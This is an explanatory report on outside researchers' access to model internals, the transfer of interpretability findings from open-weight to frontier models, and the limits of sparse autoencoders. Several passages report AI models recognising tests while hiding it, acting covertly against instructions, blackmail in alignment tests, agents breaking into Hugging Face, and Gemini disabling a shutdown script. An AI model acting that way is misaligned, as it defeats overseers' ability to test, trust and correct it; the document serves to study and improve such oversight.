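Small models can be far behind the frontier. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that the first Gemma Scope covers, scores 119.5 on Epoch's index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. A researcher using Gemma 2 9B in 2026 was therefore studying a model about 40 points behind the frontier, five times the gap for the best open-weight models.

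### A terabyte of memory

The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. At 8 bits (one byte) each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs holds 640 gigabytes, so the parameters alone require two servers. Renting sixteen GPUs at $2.50 an hour each costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month.

Most models of this size are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network on each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters but use about 32 billion at a time. Running them therefore takes much less computation than running other models of the same size, but the whole network still has to fit into memory, because the next token may need a different part.

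Researchers can halve the memory to 500 gigabytes by storing each parameter in 4 bits. The model then fits on one server, but the lower precision can slightly alter the activations they want to study. Alternatively, they can use a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which hold about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for the 1,000-gigabyte version and a little room for its activations. A well-funded group could rent such a server for a few weeks, but might struggle to keep it for the length of a doctorate.

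Using a large open-weight model through a hosting service is much cheaper, because thousands of customers share the same GPUs. Several companies host Kimi and GLM models this way and charge by the token. But these services normally return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so an open-weight model used this way is hardly more useful to an interpretability researcher than a closed one.

### Shared services for looking inside large models

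The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shares the cost in the same way but also gives access to the models' internals. Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a programming library from the same project.

A researcher might want to know what happens when layer 40 of a model receives activations from a different prompt. She writes a few lines of code with the nnsight library to specify the layer and the change. The library turns these into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's server, which runs the model, makes the change, and returns only the values she asked for. The weights never leave the server, and she can do this from a laptop. NDIF has offered models as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes at their original 16 bits per parameter.

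The service suits experiments on a few thousand prompts better than training a dictionary, which would occupy the shared machines for a long time. The choice of models also depends on NDIF's hardware and staff, so researchers may have to wait for a new model to be added.

Neuronpedia, a website run by the small non-profit Decode Research, requires even less equipment. Visitors can look up a feature, see the passages where it fires, and strengthen or weaken it in a live model. When Anthropic released code for its circuit-tracing method in 2025, it also used the site to let outsiders trace circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

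The tool from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, a more recent example, builds on the Jacobian lens. That earlier method estimates which concepts a model represents at a middle layer by calculating how small changes there would affect the output. It averages these effects over many positions in text, some of which add only noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tool groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. They published the code and a Neuronpedia demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders can therefore use a method from Anthropic within weeks, though not on Claude.

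### Who gets inside closed models?

Government institutes usually get early access to new models, but often only as privileged customers. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice says most evaluations should have at least 20 working days. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's research requires open weights.

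Companies also arrange tests with independent evaluators. OpenAI gave outside groups secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes a broader exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR admits that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it challenged.

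Fellowships let individual researchers work more closely with a company. The Anthropic Fellows Program has advertised its projects as relying mainly on open-weight models and public APIs, and Ayonrinde's project in the program used Qwen, an open-weight model. Anthropic gives fellows money and advice from its researchers, but apparently not access to Claude's activations.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual tests just before release were not enough. The attack happened long before any release, so those tests could not have prevented it.

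Anthropic has kept its promise more fully. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish.

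Anthropic has also drawn criticism for its choice of evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group.

OpenAI's four agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study one large training run. A critic told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive talk with any employee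 who isn't on an approved list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that these terms make it easy for the company to hide things, thezvi reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

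### Does any of this include activations?

Goodfire's access almost certainly lets its researchers read activations, because its agreement covers "model internals", which they could hardly analyse otherwise. For every other outside team, the published descriptions are either unclear on this or suggest that the team cannot read activations.

| Outside team | Company | What it gets | Activations? |
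|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Best internal models, raw chain of thought | Not mentioned |
| METR, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Possibly |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Almost certainly |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Some models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Not mentioned |
| METR, from November 2026 | OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Not mentioned |
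| Transluce | OpenAI | Some models, alignment tests and their results | Not mentioned |

According to ITPro, OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints and source code. A checkpoint contains a model's weights, so anyone who had a copy could read every activation. But METR's agreement is for "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means prompting them and reading the answers.

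METR may have more access at Anthropic. Anthropic's safety teams read and alter activations when they assess a new model, and METR is supposed to have similar tools. Neither organisation seems to have said publicly whether those tools give METR access to activations. Even if they do, METR's six researchers may do little interpretability, because they must also examine incidents, monitoring and company practices.

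Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the strongest case that evaluators need access to activations. It focuses mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote in 0.8% of cases that it might be in a test. Probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs of the same belief in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns connected with this belief, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

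Anthropic's own staff produced these results, and outsiders can't repeat them. A second team's check would be useful because the results depend on how well the tools work. For example, a probe meant to detect a model's belief that it is being tested can also respond to an ordinary mention of tests.

A related experiment by Apollo and OpenAI did not need activations, but it still required more than ordinary customer access. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test raised the rate at which it acted covertly against its instructions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The method can't find beliefs that the model never writes down.

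### Why companies refuse, and what outsiders propose

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Companies worry most about their weights, because anyone who copied them would have the whole model. Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

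Researchers can do interpretability without a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors could look inside a model with little security risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which the model stays on the company's servers and outsiders send requests through a special API. NDIF works this way with open-weight models. A company could run a similar system for a closed model and record every request.

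Someone who could download unlimited activations could still start to copy the model by training transcoders on them. A company could prevent this by limiting how much data leaves its servers. For the invented 60-layer model in the previous section, one layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens take up 1.4 gigabytes. A probe that runs on the server and sends back one score per prompt would return only a few kilobytes. Training a full set of dictionaries takes far too many activations to send out, so it would have to happen on the company's machines.

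Other protections are less ready. Secure enclaves, areas of a computer that even its owner can't look into, currently need everyone involved to be online at once. Cryptographic proofs that a company ran the right test on the right model are still too slow for large computations.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because anyone who reads activations at every layer learns the model's depth and width. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Anthropic says it can't publish everything partly because some details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Confidentiality agreements and redactions should address most of these risks. Anthropic's papers describe features in Claude without giving the model's width, so outsiders could publish findings under the same restriction.

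Companies also need staff to vet visitors, set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard agreements and a single contact person for each evaluation. If each outside team took up a quarter of one researcher's time, ten teams would use about 5% of the working time of the roughly 50 people who do interpretability at Anthropic. That would matter to a small team but be trivial for the company as a whole.

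On-site work avoids several of these problems because visitors use the company's machines and nothing has to leave the building. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen it for their embedded evaluators. It works for a team of six on a four-month visit, but hundreds of university researchers around the world would need remote access.

Companies have little legal reason to build one. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which it describes as best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think that text-only access currently counts as best practice, grey-box access as the state of the art, and white-box access as more innovative. If they are right, a company can comply without showing outsiders any activations. Apollo wants governments to issue guidelines that count access to activations as part of the state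 of the art whenever a model might be hiding its abilities or recognising tests.

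## Do findings on open-weight models hold for frontier models?

Interpretability methods usually carry over from one large language model to another. Specific mechanisms carry over less reliably, because some appear only in larger models. Conclusions about safety carry over least reliably, because the same intervention can have different effects in two models, even two from the same developer. This limits what researchers outside the AI companies can establish about frontier models, since they can rarely examine the internals of any models except open-weight ones.

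### The Jacobian lens, from Claude to Qwen

The Jacobian lens is a good test of whether methods carry over, because researchers have tried it on closed models and on open-weight models of very different sizes. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), using it to read concepts that Claude models were representing but not writing down.

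The lens turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say. Researchers first calculate how a tiny change in those activations, *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>, would alter the activations at the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. This gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over about 1,000 passages of text and apply the result to the activations they want to read:

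*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

scores = *W* norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here *W* is the token-scoring matrix described earlier, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The readout is the set of highest-scoring tokens. The average Jacobian shows what a concept generally makes the model likely to say, whereas a Jacobian from a single passage would mostly show how the model used the concept in that passage.

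When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction in the activations with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They confirmed their key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he describes how he and two researchers he was mentoring, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B.

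| What the lens showed or changed in Claude | Result in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| The model holds a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| The model uses English concepts for text in other languages | Replicated |
| The model represents the correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
| The model represents a concept that a passage only hints at | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
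| The model uses an intermediate fact to reach an answer | Unclear, since swapping the answer itself worked better |
| The model plans a rhyme | Did not replicate |
| The model works through arithmetic in steps | Did not replicate |

The lens clearly worked on Qwen, but only some of the findings about Claude replicated there. Nanda thinks the two failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The facts in the multi-step test may also have been too easy, since a model that represents France and Paris in similar ways might find the capital without first working out the country.

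Nanda's group used only 25 passages for the replication, instead of 1,000. A trial on Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, needed only four passages and an hour on eight H200 chips. Renting the chips would cost about $20 at the price used earlier. The group didn't check the lens for this larger model very carefully.

Other researchers have improved the lens using open-weight models. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a version that treats some nonlinear steps in each layer as fixed when calculating the derivatives, so fewer errors build up on the way back through the model. When a model was given a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the original only at layer 14. The improvement was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent in the smallest models tested. A group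 that could afford to test only small models would probably have abandoned the idea.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey later built the same change into Anthropic's improved lens, so work on open-weight models influenced the company's methods. But Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and a demonstration on Qwen isn't good evidence that the improvement helps on Claude. Researchers can now compare open-weight models more easily, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight of them, ranging from 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters.

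The Jacobian lens doesn't work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens, an older method that applies *W* directly to a middle layer's activations. On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse on one measure at all 11 layers, and using 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. A new architecture could cause other problems. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run their activations through the same layers several times, and treats a failure there as a clue to how the architecture works. Outsiders often don't know whether a closed model has an unusual design like this.

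A theory of why the lens works would help predict where it will fail. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, directions in which a small change grows through the later layers in much the same way across contexts. This is partly because the lens averages over many passages. If a feature pushes the output one way in half of the passages and the opposite way in the rest, its effects cancel and the lens misses it. So the lens should work on a closed model whose important features are coherent, but nobody can check whether they are coherent without access to the model's activations.

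### Planning that appears only in larger models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether models choose a word in advance and write the text before it to fit. They traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They called this the largest study of feature circuits in open models to date, although 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

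They set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word has to cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it also has to shape the words leading up to that word so that they fit (backward planning). Predicting the word with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because if a model always wrote the same sentence, a probe could predict every word without the model planning anything.

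The simplest test used unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to select the noun before it produces "a" or "an". All five models did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" when "an" was correct, doing so more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always produced "a".

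The ability seems to appear suddenly at 14 billion parameters if one looks only at the models' answers, but the circuits show it starting to form in smaller models. Features for the planned word also appeared in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and strengthening them to five times their usual level made "an" much more likely. When these models got the article wrong, far fewer planning features were active. The smallest models seldom had any.

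The models did not plan ahead in this way when they wrote rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and asked each model to write the second. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When they changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme made it no more likely than the words of the original line did. The models seemed to choose the rhyme near the end of the line rather than build the line around it.

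Lindsey and colleagues had found the opposite in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about a man grabbing a carrot, the model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Qwen-3 came out about six months after Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a newer open-weight model can lack a mechanism that an older closed one has. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues published selected successes while Hanna and Ameisen averaged over many couplets. But Gurnee and colleagues also changed the wording before a rhyme in a newer Claude model, and Nanda's group couldn't reproduce the Gurnee group's poetry results on Qwen3.6-27B.

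The largest Qwen-3 models did plan some short phrases. A feature for "night" could activate early enough for the model to set up the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen switched on such features in ordinary prose, larger models adapted the surrounding words more often. The researchers suspect this is an early form of a mechanism that becomes more reliable in larger models.

### Mechanisms that models share

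Other mechanisms look similar in models of very different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuits for multi-step facts in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, resemble those in Claude, a much larger closed model from another company. An outsider who traced how Gemma gets from Dallas to Austin would have learned something true about Claude too.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a division inside Claude that may exist in Llama. They split the internal representation of a concept into two parts, one made from a few of the lens's word directions and the other containing everything else. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the representation. But when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

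Viswanath made the same division in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and then inserted each part separately. The model reported the concept from the first part but didn't detect the second. This was one person's informal experiment, but it agrees with the results on Claude and used a different developer's model.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close match in the other models. A finding about a particular neuron is therefore unlikely to carry over to a closed model, though a finding about a type of feature or the order of steps in a circuit might.

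### Awareness of being tested

Researchers have looked inside both open-weight and closed models for awareness of being tested. The findings for the two kinds of model match on whether this awareness exists, but differ on what happens when researchers suppress it.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction between tests and ordinary use followed a power law as models got larger. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), compared this internal signal with what six open-weight models wrote.

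Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction for test awareness. At each model's best layer, this direction separated real chats from test questions with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Test questions and real chats also differ in style, which may account for some of this separation.

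Another AI found no written sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between the internal and written signals never exceeded 0.19. Claude Mythos Preview also showed internal signs of suspecting a test much more often than it wrote about one. Both open-weight and closed models may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

Training had a similar effect on a frontier model and an open-weight one. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during training. The open-weight Olmo3-32B showed written signs of this awareness in 0.9% of answers before fine-tuning, 3.4% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

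A probe that works on one model can fail on another if researchers use it at the same depth. In Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, the signal at the last token of the prompt was clear only in the earliest layers and fell to chance in later ones. The layers where models represent test awareness also shift as models get larger, according to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). To use such a probe on a closed model, researchers would have to find the right layer again.

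Results from suppressing test awareness are harder to compare. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude could bring out harmful behaviour it had not shown before. Anthropic reported a similar effect in the system card for a later Claude model, quoted on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one test-awareness direction moderately increased misbehaviour, while other directions and random controls had much smaller effects.

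AISI's Model Transparency team tried the same approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Gala Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that directions unrelated to testing, including one about where to put a book, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the test-awareness directions did. The article is labelled as AI-generated and relies on a single post, so it is weak evidence for the details.

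Claude and GLM-5 may differ, but the experiments may also have used different kinds of controls. A random direction often has little effect because the model doesn't use it for anything. A direction taken from two contrasting sentences about books reflects something the model represents, so it is a stricter control. If Anthropic's random controls were too weak, the effect in Claude might have less to do with test awareness than it appears. Work on an open-weight model would then have exposed a problem with an experiment on a closed one.

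Another problem with such interventions, according to Nanda, is that suppressing a word like "fake" may just stop the model from writing it, and what a model has already written affects what it does next.

Open-weight models also differ enough from one another that results from one are not a dependable guide to closed models such as Claude or GPT. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that test awareness affected safety behaviour differently in different open reasoning models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for test awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39% in tests by the Singapore company Neo Research.

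There is even less evidence to compare on reasoning that models don't write out. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. The experiments that Nanda's group couldn't reproduce on Qwen included the arithmetic ones. Hanna and Ameisen write that they couldn't study cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer, because models of 14 billion parameters or fewer struggle with complex planning tasks.

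### Is a lag of a few months harmless?

If open-weight models are only a few months behind, perhaps outside researchers can study today's frontier models by waiting for their open-weight equivalents. The case for this is that most models of both kinds are transformers that learn to predict text and then go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

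Some internal directions also persist through later training. In Olmo, the direction for test awareness existed before fine-tuning. It changed noticeably in the first stage of fine-tuning but hardly at all after that, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between later versions, where 1 means identical.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a model they had trained to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a program uses) to its Python code during tests. A steering direction taken from the model before this training still made the trained model behave during tests as it would in normal use. If frontier models work the same way, a company's undisclosed training might leave many useful directions intact.

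But a direction can stay the same while its effect changes. In Olmo, steering affected the model's output more after each stage of training. A researcher could correctly identify test awareness in an open-weight model and still misjudge how much it affects a closed model that has had far more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning might also change how models plan. During ordinary text training, a model that fails to plan for "an accountant" and predicts "a" is still given "an" before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, two models with similar benchmark scores could plan to different extents because one had more reinforcement learning.

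Waiting for a comparable open-weight model also can't help with misbehaviour that happens before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation. An open-weight model with similar abilities could be released months later without the same tendency, especially if the tendency came from a particular training task.

A delay of a few months is therefore a small problem for developing methods, and probably acceptable for studying common mechanisms such as the recall of facts. It is much more serious for deciding whether a particular closed model is safe. The actual delay for interpretability is probably more than a year.

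### How to measure transfer directly

Outside researchers could directly test whether findings on open-weight models hold for a closed model by predicting what will happen inside it before anyone runs the experiment. They could choose 50 such findings, including circuits, probes and interventions that change safety behaviour. For each one, they would publish the prompts, the intervention, the expected effect and the result that would count as a failure.

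Company staff or embedded evaluators would then run the experiments on the closed model. They would need to find the right layers again using a separate set of prompts, since a method could otherwise fail just because the signal was in different layers. They should also include tougher controls, like the book direction in the GLM-5 experiment. The company would have to agree in advance to publish every result, so that it couldn't report only the reassuring ones.

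Some of the 50 should involve behaviour that researchers planted, such as the type hints. If the company trained the same habit into its closed model, everyone would know the correct answer, so a failed prediction would be easier to interpret. The rest should involve behaviour that nobody planted, because planted habits may be unusually simple inside the model.

The researchers would also need to repeat the 50 experiments on a second open-weight model from another developer, for comparison. Suppose 35 findings (70%) held in the closed model, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If 36 held in the second open-weight model, closed models would seem no harder to predict than other unfamiliar models. If 48 held, the lower rate in the closed model would probably be due to something about that model, such as its size or training.

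Outsiders could run a more limited version of this test without a company's permission. They would use findings from models of about 8 billion parameters to make predictions about the largest open-weight models, then check those predictions. This would show how much researchers miss by studying small models, but not how a closed model's secret training affects the results. The full test would require a company's cooperation, but little computing power unless it involved training new dictionaries of features.

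## Is a lack of resources what holds interpretability back?

A lack of resources is only part of what holds interpretability back. The field is small and has little access to closed frontier models, but its best-funded teams have also met problems that more staff and computing power did not solve. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers, who had plenty of both, found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a much simpler method on a practical task.

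Some people attribute interpretability's slow progress to a shortage of people, computing power and access to frontier models, in which case growth should speed the work up. Others think the field lacks methods that work, so a larger field would mostly produce more of the same. We can compare these explanations by looking at the teams inside AI companies. Their lead should keep growing as they spend more if resources are the main constraint, but they should get stuck on the same problems as everyone else if the lack of methods is.

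### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

Researchers had worked on SAEs for years without a good way to tell whether the features they found were the right ones, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried SAEs on a task that people care about for other reasons, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open-weight models.

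The usual tool for this job is a linear probe on all the activations at one layer. An SAE probe uses only *k* of the SAE's features instead:

score = *v*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub> + *b*

Here each *a* is the strength of one feature, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *v* and the constant *b*. The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. Because it uses only a few meaningful features, it should be less likely to learn accidental cues, such as a punctuation mark that happens to be common in the harmful examples.

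They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for a word count, so a probe that merely detected dangerous words would fail. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

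The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on prompts like its training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every feature, but it was significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE seems to have lost information about harmful intent, so choosing its features more carefully would not have fixed the problem.

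SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, which the researchers then removed. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

The team decided to put less work into improving SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Other groups' poor results also influenced this decision, such as those from using SAEs to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. The team kept SAEs for exploring behaviour that nobody could yet explain.

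Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on a few human concepts would help. This is a fair objection to the 20-feature comparison, but it doesn't explain why a probe on the full reconstruction did worse. Marks also pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. If such a probe performs best, interpretability as a whole may be less necessary for that task, which is more worrying for the field than the failure of one tool.

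Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on other classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed better at finding accidental cues and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare SAEs with, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

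### Where the evidence on SAEs stands now

By October 2026 there were enough studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see why they disagreed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 of them in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They separate four claims that researchers often treat as one: that an SAE recovers the model's real structure, that its features have clear meanings, that the features take part in the model's own computation, and that they are useful for some task. There can be good evidence for one of these claims without any for another.

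Some of the disagreement comes from weak comparisons. In one set of studies, SAE classifiers beat probes that read only the last token of a text. When other researchers used probes that combined information from the whole text, the SAE's advantage shrank. In a test of how well each method could control the language a model writes in, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and directions taken from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

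Successful interventions can mislead too. The survey describes a case in which researchers changed a direction inside a model and got the answer they predicted. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The intervention had therefore worked through a pathway that the model didn't normally use. An experiment like this can show how to control a model without showing how it works.

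More computing power would not necessarily solve these problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A team could therefore spend more on training and reconstruct the data better, but still find mostly the wrong features. In several settings that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, SAEs even scored similarly on standard measures whether they were applied to trained models or to models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

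In one experiment with 128 true features, an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and a larger budget doesn't reveal it.

SAEs can still be useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues think a reusable list of features can help researchers explore questions they haven't yet defined precisely, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson of the Anthropic Fellows Program were still developing new versions. But the hope that a large enough SAE would list everything in a model has little support. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field during the early excitement, and that different teams then mapped the same model and got different maps.

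### From reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability"

In December 2025 Smith and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's team went further and wrote that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a safety problem, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a test. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a current model, and try the simplest methods first, developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

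They were disappointed with the progress of reverse-engineering, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but later decided that they had learned little from these two measures about what SAEs were good for. Existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps.

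More money would not obviously remove some of the obstacles they list. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch off the part they are studying. This can make an important part look unimportant, and repeating the experiment would not correct the error.

AI progress also gave the team better things to study, because models had begun to show behaviour that researchers had previously only worried about, such as deception and recognising when they were being tested. The team thought very powerful AI was likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it preferred work that would be useful in that time.

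The researchers needed no interpretability tools for one of their examples. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

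This change of direction is good evidence that interpretability is short of methods, because Google DeepMind had the computing power to train more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope* and its researchers could study the company's own frontier models. But limited staff and time also influenced the decision. The team still calls reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, and its advice is about what an additional researcher should work on. With ten times as many people and no deadline, the team might have continued reverse-engineering alongside the new work.

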